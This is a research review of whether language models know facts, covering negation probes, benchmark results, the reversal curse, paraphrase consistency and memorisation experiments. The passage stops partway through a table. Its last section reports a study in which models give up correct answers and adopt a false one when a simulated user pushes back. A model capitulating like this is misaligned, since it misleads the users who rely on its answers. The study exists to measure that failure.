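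"Birds" is ambiguous in a similar way, since some birds fly and others don't, but "Anatoly Alexine" normally refers to one man. Someone who writes that he was not born in a certain city is probably correcting a mistake, and would name a plausible wrong city such as Kiev. A good predictor should then give Kiev a higher probability than Moscow after "not". BERT-large still favoured Moscow, at about 30% to Kiev's 22%. The objection is therefore strong for birds, the example in the paper's title, but much weaker for the named people and places that make up most of LAMA.

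If BERT's 74% for "fly" after "Birds cannot" does not show confidence in a falsehood, then its 61% after "Birds can" does not show confidence in a truth, and LAMA's results are no longer evidence that BERT knows these facts. Kassner and Schütze also criticised these probabilities as a measure of confidence. They objected that LAMA gives a model no way to indicate that it lacks an answer, and that models have trouble distinguishing guesses based on their training text from guesses based on nothing.

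### Having a fact and failing to use it

A beginner in German who hasn't learned the word "nicht" might complete "Vögel können nicht ____" ("Birds cannot ____") with "fliegen" ("fly"), even though she knows that birds can fly. BERT's mistake might be similar, in that the model has stored the fact but doesn't apply "not" to it correctly.

*Understanding by Understanding Not* provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained BERT-base further on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ____". The penalty was −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "soul" in the gap. This penalty grows as p approaches 1, which discourages the model from repeating the word. A different penalty, used on pairs without "not", kept the model close to its old predictions. They used 20,000 examples for each penalty, none of them from LAMA.

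After this training, the share of negated T-REx questions for which BERT produced the excluded word fell from 21.4% to 11.9%. For Google-RE, it fell from 3.8% to 1.1%. Scores on the original questions barely changed, going from 29.1% to 29.3% on T-REx. Training can therefore change how BERT handles "not" while leaving its positive answers almost unchanged, as one would expect if handling negation and recalling facts were separate abilities.

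But an output can change for poor reasons. The retrained BERT, called BERTNOT, completed "Charles Nodier did not die in ____" with "vain". Singh and colleagues note that adding random noise whenever "not" appears would also change a model's answers, so they looked at hidden states instead, in BERTNOT, RoBERTa and a related model called DeBERTa.

The researchers first trained a linear probe to detect whether a sentence contained "not". Its accuracy was about 98% on the final layer of all three models, and fell to around chance when they replaced "not" with a random string of three characters, so the models' representations clearly encoded the word. They then trained a second probe on 1,000 plain statements to separate true ones ("Germany is a member of NATO") from false ones ("Germany is a member of OPEC"), and tested it on new statements with and without "not".

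| Model | Accuracy on plain statements (%) | Accuracy on negated statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78 | 26 |
| DeBERTa | 76 | 26 |
| BERTNOT | 75 | 19 |

The probe mislabelled most of the negated statements, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to label "Germany is not a member of NATO" as true because it responded to the claim being negated and ignored the "not". BERTNOT did no better than the other models, although its training had targeted negation.

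Singh and colleagues conclude that these models encode the truth of the plain claim and the presence of "not" separately, and do not combine them. A linear probe trained on both plain and negated statements reached only 58% to 68% accuracy. A small neural network trained on both reached 75% to 85%, but it could combine the two signals itself by reversing its output whenever it detected "not".

The experiment is good evidence that models can detect negation without applying it, but weaker evidence that they store facts rather than word associations. The researchers took the wrong answers for their false statements from RoBERTa's own predictions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting that "Germany" is more strongly associated with "NATO" than with "OPEC". That association would remain after "not" was inserted and would produce the same pattern of scores. A truth direction that worked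 both with and without "not" would be stronger evidence that models store facts.

### Judging correctly and writing falsehoods

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, found a similar split in much larger models that write whole sentences. They gave each model 4,000 common-sense claims, half true and half false, in two forms. One was a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" The other was a set of keywords ("lion, located at, ocean") with an instruction to write a short, factual sentence. Since the keywords fix the content, the model mainly has to decide whether to include a negation, and the researchers scored that decision. Their automatic scoring agreed with human judgement in 95 of 100 cases.

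The table shows results for the false claims, where the right response is "no" or a negative sentence. Each prompt contained a few worked examples.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Correct yes-or-no answers (%) | Correct sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 | 58.9 | 28.4 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 2 | 81.0 | 15.9 |
| Codex | 2 | 81.7 | 38.0 |
| InstructGPT, third version | 2 | 81.3 | 58.1 |
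| ChatGPT | 2 | 82.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 85.7 | 78.4 |

Flan-T5 answered "no" to four questions in five, yet wrote a negative sentence for fewer than one claim in six. Chen and colleagues call this a belief conflict and trace it to the training text. They cite a count that found negation in 23% to 30% of sentences in general text, but people seldom write down that lions don't live in the ocean, because readers already know it. Answers to questions are more evenly split between "yes" and "no".

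Several of their checks fit this explanation. Three of the best models did worst on false claims whose keywords often appear together in ordinary text, and they tended to write sentences like "worms can eat birds". One version of InstructGPT wrote more correct negative sentences when the prompt contained more negative examples. Asking it to answer a question with a sentence, instead of writing one from keywords, nearly closed the gap. Without examples, it began about 85% of these replies with "yes" or "no", in effect turning the writing task back into the judging task. Rarity cannot fully explain the failures, though, because BERT also failed on a corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

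Chen and colleagues treat the yes-or-no answer as what the model believes and the sentence it writes as a failure to express that belief. A sceptic could ask why the answer should count for more than the sentence. A weak association between "lion" and "ocean" might be enough to produce "no", and a person who denied a claim when asked but asserted it in her own writing would not seem to have a settled view. Still, a model that answers correctly for about 80% of both true and false claims must have some information that separates them, and a test that looked only at its written sentences would have missed this.

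The result is weaker evidence about pretraining on its own, because the models that clearly judged claims well but wrote incorrect sentences about them had all had post-training. GPT-3, the only model in the table without instruction training, judged just 67.5% of all the claims correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, it wrote correct sentences for 79.8% of the false claims but only 30.9% of the true ones, so it was now adding negation far too often.

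### Which version of the argument survives

Failing a negated probe doesn't show that BERT lacks the fact. A model that mishandles "not" will fail the probe whether or not it has stored the fact, and the example of Jessica's smoking shows that BERT mishandles "not" even when it has nothing to recall. Versions of this failure appear in gap-filling, short invented stories, hidden states and sentences that models write from keywords, so it isn't a quirk of one test format.

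BERT's failures at negation still support the narrower claim that it does not use facts reliably. To use a fact reliably, a model has to apply it to sentences that deny it as well as to sentences that state it, and BERT often does not. This claim assumes nothing about what the model has stored, and it is close to what Kassner and Schütze wrote.

Whether a model that fails at negation still knows the fact depends on how we define knowledge. By LAMA's definition it does, because it correctly fills in the blank in the affirmative sentence. If knowledge requires truth-tracking, a model that is as likely to produce a claim as its denial does not know the fact. Experiments can show how a model behaves, but not which definition to use.

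Even the claim about reliable use holds only for some models. RoBERTa-large often responded correctly to "not" where BERT-large did not, and ChatGPT, given ten examples, was only seven percentage points worse at writing negative facts than at judging them.

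## Have larger and instruction-trained models learned negation?

ChatGPT is much larger than BERT and has had post-training, so either difference could explain why it handles negation better. Later studies help separate the two. They cover base models, instruction-trained models (post-trained to follow requests), and reasoning models (also post-trained to write out intermediate steps before answering).

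These studies measure three different abilities. For the sentence "The man does not own a dog", the first is changing the output in response to the "not". The second is reversing the judgement, so that a model that accepts "The man owns a dog" rejects this sentence. The third is drawing the right consequences, for instance that the man may still own a mammal, because he could have a cat.

### Larger base models

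*Language models are not naysayers* reports tests of GPT-Neo and OPT, two families of openly released base models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. One test used 3,360 negated statements, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ____", each with a list of words that would make it false, in this case "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The error score was the share of probability among a model's top few predictions that fell on the listed words. It stayed below 15% but rose with model size, and the smallest GPT-Neo did about as well as BERT-base. The researchers concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

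The test can't quite show this, because it penalises models for knowing facts. A small model that never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller will seldom write "painkiller" after "isn't a kind of", and the test counts that as a success. Still, when the prompt supplied the fact, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ____", the models repeated the excluded word far more often than without the first sentence, much as BERT repeated misprimes.

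Size didn't help these models draw inferences either. On most of the inference tests, including items like the one about the dog and the mammal, they did no better than guessing, and the largest model was often worse than the smaller ones. Only the most recent instruction-trained models in the study did better than chance.

### Instruction training and the word "false"

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, tested whether models could reverse a judgement. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and asked models to label each one true or false. From the fact that bills (beaks) are part of birds, for example, they made four kinds of sentence by adding "never" and by replacing "birds" with an unrelated term. The table gives the percentage of each kind that a model labelled correctly. (A few sentences about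 antonyms have different labels from the examples.)

| Model | Training | "Bills are commonly part of birds" (true) | "Bills are never part of birds" (false) | "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" (false) | "Bills are never part of human bodies" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Base | 96.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
| Falcon 40B | Base | 90.9 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 83.3 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Instructions | 64.3 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 16.6 |
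| Vicuna 13B | Dialogue | 83.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 2.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Instructions | 86.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 6.2 |

The base models labelled nearly every statement true, including obvious falsehoods about human bodies. We can infer little about negation from this, because a model that can't use the labels "true" and "false" in this format would fail whether or not a statement contained "never".

Instruction training replaced this mistake with another. Flan-T5 judged most affirmative sentences correctly, so it had the relevant information and could use the labels. But it labelled almost every negative sentence false, whether it was true or not. It treated negation as a sign of falsehood instead of reversing its judgement of the corresponding affirmative sentence.

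García-Ferrero and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna on about 268,000 of the sentences. It reached 95.7% on sentences built from new word pairs, compared with about 90% for two native speakers who checked a sample. A copy of Vicuna trained only on affirmative sentences scored about 96% on new affirmative sentences but about 6% on negative ones, so it was ignoring the negation. Another copy, trained on affirmative sentences and on negatives that deny a whole clause ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers"), scored only 34.6% on sentences like "Bricks are made of clay in no context". Training on negatives like the bricks example did carry over to ones like the kissing example. Fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy on the kinds of negation it was trained on and some related ones, but it didn't reliably give the model a general rule.

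### Separating a failure of negation from a missing fact

To tell whether a model mishandled "not" or never had the fact, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, asked every question in both forms and supplied a passage that contained the answer. One passage is from a news story about a children's book on Jimi Hendrix:

| | Original | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Question (shortened) | Who set his guitar on fire at Monterey? | Who did not set his guitar on fire at Monterey? |
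| Right answer | Jimi Hendrix | Anyone else, such as Gary Golio, who wrote the book |
| Answer from Mistral-7B | Jimi Hendrix | Jimi Hendrix |

Kim and colleagues call this error negation blindness. Their score for it is

(questions where the model answers the original correctly and gives the same answer to the negation) / (all questions)

A model that misses the original question adds nothing to the top of this fraction, so ignorance doesn't count as blindness.

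The models tested were ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and an instruction-trained Mistral-7B. The worst results came from multiple choice. Llama answered 95% of the original questions correctly but only 31% of the negated ones, although choosing at random among the four options would have avoided the excluded answer 75% of the time. Its blindness score, the share of questions it got right in the original form but wrong when negated, was 67.7%. It got 68.8% of the negated questions wrong, so not knowing the fact could explain only about one in sixty of its errors. When the models answered in their own words, their blindness scores ranged from 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 43% for ChatGPT.

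Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models did better in every format. On multiple choice, the blindness score of the 405-billion-parameter model was 37 points lower than that of the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-Neo showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the newer models were trained differently, or because Kim and colleagues' score doesn't give credit for not knowing the answer. But blindness was worse for well-known answers. Llama's score was 31 points higher on questions about the most popular quarter of entities than on those about the least popular quarter, so strongly learned answers are evidently harder to exclude.

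Asking the models to think step by step lowered the average score of all four (lower is better). Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell the most, from 40.8% to 29.0%. But ChatGPT's score on yes-or-no questions rose from 30.9% to 35.4%. Training a model to reason had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed blindness on 46.9% of open questions before such training and 17.4% after it, while its accuracy on the original questions fell by less than three points. When the trained model had answered the original question correctly, it still repeated that answer about a fifth of the time.

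### Noticing "not" in 2026

These failures persist in much newer models. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, covering facts, reasoning about invented people and places, and the contents of images. They negated each original question by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" Mumbai and Paris are correct answers to the negated question, and New Delhi is the typical error.

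All the models below have had post-training. Yoon and colleagues counted repetition only where a model had answered the original question correctly. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages leave out the two image benchmarks.

| Model | Correct on original questions (%) | Of those, same answer after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 |
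| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 |

Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than Gemma 3 27B. Neither was the most capable system available by October 2026, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

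"What is not the capital of India?" is also an odd question, and a reader might well assume a slip and answer "New Delhi" to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately not for naturalness, so some of the repeated answers may reflect a charitable reading of a strange question. However, their score is generous in counting any different answer as a change, even if it is also wrong.

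The researchers also looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see what "not" does. They examined only cases where the model gave a suitable alternative, and found three effects. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between words, retrieve less information about the original answer. Others strengthen the general category, such as "a capital city". Some individual units in the network promote one particular member of that category, often the same one whatever answer the model has to exclude. If that member is Paris, the model will do well when asked what is not the capital of India or Spain, but is likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?"

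Yoon and colleagues found that when the question was negated, one head's attention to the words that identify the answer (such as "Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. So "not" affected the network in both, but in the failures the effect was too weak to change the original answer. The model also repeated that answer more often when it was more confident in it, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for well-known entities. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude.

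To fix this, they trained Gemma 3 12B to exaggerate the shift that "not" already produces, with a larger shift required when the model was more confident in its original answer. After training on one of the factual benchmarks, the model changed its answer in 96.6% of held-out cases from that benchmark, up from 58.1%. On the other five, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original questions. They also tried the kind of penalty used to train BERTNOT. The model then changed its answers slightly more often, but only 58% of the new answers on the other benchmarks belonged to the right category, a problem similar to "Charles Nodier did not die in vain".

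### Reversing a yes-or-no judgement

With yes-or-no questions, a model doesn't have to find an alternative answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used them to test models on words such as "probably" and "might". A typical item pairs the statement that a man called Savir will probably go to a party with the question "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is yes, or no if "true" is changed to "false". They tested 29 models, nearly all open and many quite small. They turned reasoning off where possible, so their results are about direct answers.

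Many of the models were biased toward one answer. On questions about valid inferences, Qwen3 0.6B was correct over 99% of the time when the right answer was yes, but 16% of the time when negation made it no. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on "yes" items and its accuracy on "no" items. By this measure, only nine of the 29 models scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

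Models answered an average of 52.3% of questions correctly when the negation was part of an adjective ("Is it incorrect that …?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that …?"), but only 33.6% when it was a separate word ("Is it not correct that …?"). The drop was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 78.5% to 17.5%, and for Claude Opus 4.7, from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These drops probably come from ambiguous wording rather than failures of logic. In ordinary English, a person who thinks Savir might be there would answer yes to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?", just as they would to "Isn't it correct that …?" Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Under that reading, the right answer to every question flips, and Sonnet 4.6's score rises from 17.5% to 82.5%, slightly better than its score on the unambiguous form. Similarly, the average accuracy on "Does it not follow that …?" would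 rise from 29.2% to roughly 70%, close to the 67.7% for "Does it follow that …?"

Some items with "false" are doubtful too. Suppose the premise is only that Savir might be at the party, and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark counts "yes" as correct because the premise doesn't establish that his presence is probable. But the premise doesn't establish that this is false either, so "no" is also a reasonable answer. This may be why even strong models did badly on negated questions about invalid inferences, with Opus 4.7 scoring 24.8%.

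The adjective form therefore gives the best evidence about reversal, although some of its items are doubtful. Gemma 4 31B scored 91.5% on it, and the two Claude models scored close to 80%. When the wording is clear, strong models can usually reverse a judgement without reasoning first, but small models often can't. Even the strong models are less consistent than one would expect of a person who understood the question.

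### Drawing the right consequences

What "not" implies can depend on a convention. A benefits office may treat an unproven claim as false, while a doctor may treat an unproven diagnosis as undecided. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow whichever convention the prompt specifies. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, consists of logical rules written in English, with answers they computed using logic programs.

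The hard cases contain loops. Suppose that Ana is on duty if Ben is not, and that Ben is on duty if Ana is not. There are two consistent possibilities: only Ana is on duty, or only Ben is. Whether Ana is on duty then depends on the convention:

| Convention | How it works | Is Ana on duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept a claim if it is true in at least one consistent possibility | Yes |
| Skeptical | Accept a claim only if it is true in all of them | No |
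| Well-founded | Leave a claim undefined if the rules settle it neither way | Undefined |
| Negation as failure | Treat a claim as false once every attempt to prove it has failed | The search never ends |

Bao and colleagues tested six models on 120 sets of rules, asking about each set under all four conventions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (a different model from Luna) answered every question correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, was almost perfect on three conventions but scored 81% on the well-founded one, where it identified the loop as undefined but then treated the result as false. The three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention.

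The researchers describe the task as unsolved below the frontier. That holds for the open models they tested, but these date from 2024 and early 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best open models of 2026. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1 32B, did not solve the task despite its reasoning training. Part of its trouble was in reporting its answer. On the undefined items, its written reasoning concluded "undefined" 80% of the time, but it chose the matching option only 26% of the time.

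The perfect scores also have limits, since the main test items were all one size and their rules were artificial. But the top two models rarely changed their answers when Bao and colleagues reordered the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and Sonnet 5 did in about 1% of cases, whereas the open models did in more than half.

Sonnet 5 worked through loops of "not" without a mistake, yet it repeated the excluded answer in about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' pairs. The tests differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. NAF-Bench defines "not" explicitly and has no familiar answer competing with the right one, while "What is not the capital of India?" has an unclear purpose and strongly suggests "New Delhi". At least for Sonnet 5, the remaining errors seem to come more from applying negation inconsistently than from being unable to handle it.

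### Why passing a negation test is not enough

A claim and its denial can't both be true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a falsehood. A model must therefore respond correctly to negation to track truth, that is, to respond differently to true and false claims. This assumes that the model understood the question as the tester meant it. A model that answers "yes" to "Is it not correct that …?" may have read the question differently without being wrong about the world.

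Consistency isn't sufficient for truth-tracking, because a model can be consistent and wrong. García-Ferrero and colleagues scored coherence separately, giving credit whenever a model put opposite labels on a pair such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds", even if both labels were wrong. They did this to measure the handling of negation apart from knowledge of the facts.

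Scoring answers against the facts doesn't fully test whether a model is sensitive to the truth. A model whose training text always gave Pisa as Dante's birthplace could accept "Dante was born in Pisa", reject "Dante was not born in Pisa", and name Florence when asked where he was not born. It would handle "not" perfectly, but all three answers would be wrong. If the text had given Florence instead, the same model would have got all three right without being any more sensitive to the truth. NAF-Bench removes real-world facts altogether, so the logic programs that supplied its answers would score 100% without any information about the world.

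## Do stored facts hold up under rewording, reversal and pressure?

Adding "not" to a question should change a model's answer, but many other changes should not. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France should answer "Paris" however the question is phrased, name France when asked which country has Paris as its capital, and keep both answers when a user insists that the capital is Lyon. A model that fails one of these tests may have memorised the wording without learning the fact, or it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that particular question, as also happens to people.

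### Rewording the question

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 phrasings of 38 relations from LAMA, such as "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____". They restricted each model's output to the possible answers for the relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA. The table shows averages over the 31 relations in which a subject has one right answer.

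| Model | Right in at least one phrasing (%) | Right in LAMA's phrasing (%) | Right in every phrasing (%) | Pairs of phrasings with the same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 65.7 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.1 | 43.2 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| Most common answer every time | 23.2 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 100 |

BERT-large got about two thirds of the facts right in at least one phrasing, but fewer than a third right in every phrasing. The two-thirds figure includes lucky guesses, since the model was tested on almost nine phrasings of each fact on average. Still, its answers to two phrasings of the same fact agreed more often when it got that fact right at least once (65% of pairs) than when it never did (48%), so it had probably learned something that did not depend on a single phrasing.

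For example, BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ____" with "Amsterdam", but it answered "Madagascar" after "is native to" and "Luxembourg" when the gap came before "-born person". People often write "native to Madagascar" about plants and animals, so the phrase "native to" may have prompted that answer. Elazar and colleagues remark that people rarely contradict themselves in this way.

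They also trained BERT-base to make similar predictions across the phrasings of three relations, while still training it to predict hidden words. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right in every phrasing rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they trained for agreement alone, without the word prediction, agreement between phrasings reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, lower than if the model had always given the most common answer.

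### Answers that come from the prompt

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tre ats a model that fails in one phrasing but succeeds in another as knowing the fact, and attributes the failure to the prompt. The researchers searched automatically for better prompts and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%, which they took as a closer lower bound on what the model knew.

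Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected that some of these prompts only matched the test's most common answers. They hid the subject as well as the object, so BERT-large had to complete "____ was born in ____" without a name. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution it produced when the subjects were included. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second prompt expresses the wrong relation, but even with no subject its predictions were much closer to the test's distribution of answers.

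Cao and colleagues then built WIKI-UNI, a test with the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx questions, but in which each relation's correct answers are all equally common. The five answers BERT-large gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. Its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA. They concluded that BERT's answers are mostly guesses based on the prompt, with moderate influence from the subject.

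That conclusion seems too strong. Giving the most common answer every time would score 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large beat those scores by about 8 and 15 points, so the subject clearly contributed to its answers. But the results do undermine the idea that a LAMA score is a lower bound on knowledge, because a prompt can raise the score without retrieving any more facts.

Rewording still affects much newer models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the researchers paraphrased them. Some of those benchmarks test reading comprehension, so not every change is a failure to recall a fact. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly but gets wrong when they are paraphrased, and treats these failures as a sign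 that the model may have the fact, but not stably.

### Reversing the fact

A paraphrase usually keeps the subject in the question and asks for the object. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that give the object and ask for the subject. They invented people and gave each a description that fit no one else, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 phrasings. They added another 30 facts in both orders to show the model that such facts can be reversed.

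| Order in training | Question in the same order (% correct) | Question in the reverse order (% correct) | Reverse order, with the sentence in the prompt (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The last column is from GPT-3 without the fine-tuning, which only had to read the sentence and reverse it. The researchers also checked whether the description made the right name more likely, even if it wasn't the top answer. They found no detectable difference in probability between the right name and a random one in any of twelve training runs. This is stronger evidence of a missing link than a wrong answer is, because even a weak or partly hidden link should have raised the right name's probability slightly.

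Swapping the two halves of a true sentence doesn't always produce another true sentence. "Robins are birds" doesn't imply "birds are robins", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a model that made this swap would be over-applying reversal. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each one fits only one person.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned from ordinary text. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. This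 test is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and post-training may have discouraged the model from giving information about private individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why one order does not teach the other

The training penalty explains much of this. For the sentence about Barrington, it is roughly

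−ln p(Daphne Barrington) − ln p(is the director of | Daphne Barrington) − ln p(A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

Training lowers this sum by making the film's title more likely after the director's name. The sum doesn't include the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after "A Journey Through Time was directed by", so training doesn't reward the model for raising it. A network could store the link in a form that works in both directions, but it can lower the sum just as well without doing so. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the update myopic, though they offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

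When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve the link from its parameters. Its attention heads can carry information from the name to where the model uses it. Pretraining also develops this ability, because documents often state a fact in one order and repeat it in the other a few lines later. A model that fails to reverse a sentence it learned in training can therefore still make the same inference when the sentence is in its prompt.

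BERT's kind of training should handle reversal better than next-word training, since it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one of the reversal tasks, while Llama scored 0%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested the explanation on the invented celebrities. BERT-large answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly after training with hidden words, while Gemma 3 4B scored close to zero after ordinary next-word training. When BERT's training never hid the name, its score fell to 0%.

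Coda-Forno and colleagues then checked the successful models' hidden states for a single representation of each fact. The states for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell the step between them from a step to some other fact. The researchers could not rule out a more complicated link between the two orders, but they conclude that the models probably stored them as separate entries, which would mean the models passed the reversal test by memorising two statements.

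In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' recall of facts in the reverse order. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of words.

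People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet or a poem. But someone who learns from a single sentence that Barrington directed a film can normally say who directed it. Berglund and colleagues know of no order effect in people as stark as the one they found in GPT-3. Fierro and colleagues discuss one definition under which believing a claim requires believing everything that follows from it. No person meets that standard, but a looser definition that counts only relevant consequences would still include the reversed statement.

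### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

A model can reproduce a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

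| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five differently worded versions, always in the same order | 41 |
| Five differently worded versions, each in random order | 96.6 |

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy as it read the text, and it learned the answers about the first half of the people almost perfectly. But it could rarely apply what it had learned to the second half, and a larger network and over a thousand passes through the text did not help. Its few correct answers were mostly birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

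Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In a model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe that read the hidden state just after "Anya Briar Forger" could identify her employer only about 2% of the time. Accuracy rose to almost 100% at the word immediately before the employer. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birth date, home town, university and degree worked at Meta, so it could not retrieve her employer from her name alone. In a model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer as soon as the name was complete.

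This is the clearest evidence in the debate that a model can memorise wording without gaining a usable fact, and varying the wording in training was enough to prevent the problem. When some people had several biographies in the training text, the model also answered better about people who had only one. Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person. Ordinary web text repeats well-known facts in many forms, so the problem should mainly affect obscure facts.

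Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in current systems. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model that had read the article up to the point where the fact appears could usually supply it or answer a question about it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reversed question might ask which band played its first gig there.

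GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. For the strongest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, yet the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Calderon and colleagues compare these recall failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue and needing time to remember it.

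The comparison fits the facts that reasoning recovers, but "encoded" is a weak standard, because a model that had memorised the article word for word would meet it. Allen-Zhu and Li's model would have met it after one biography. On reversed questions, the models did worse than on direct questions when they had to produce an answer, but no worse when they could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues infer that the reversed fact is present and the model fails to recall it. However, a model could succeed without a stored link from the club to the band. If the list includes "Oasis", the model can work forwards from the band to the club, and a reasoning model could do the same by proposing several bands and checking each.

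### Pressure from a user

BERT lost many correct answers when a misleading word came before the question. A more natural version of this for chat models is a user telling them that a right answer is wrong. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept the ones it answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then pressed the model for up to four turns, contradicting it, asserting a specific false answer, repeating that answer and appealing to an authority. If the model adopted the false answer, the researchers asked the question again in the same conversation and in a new one.

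| Model | Questions kept | Adopted the false answer (%) | Of those, correct later in the same conversation (%) | Of those, correct in a new conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
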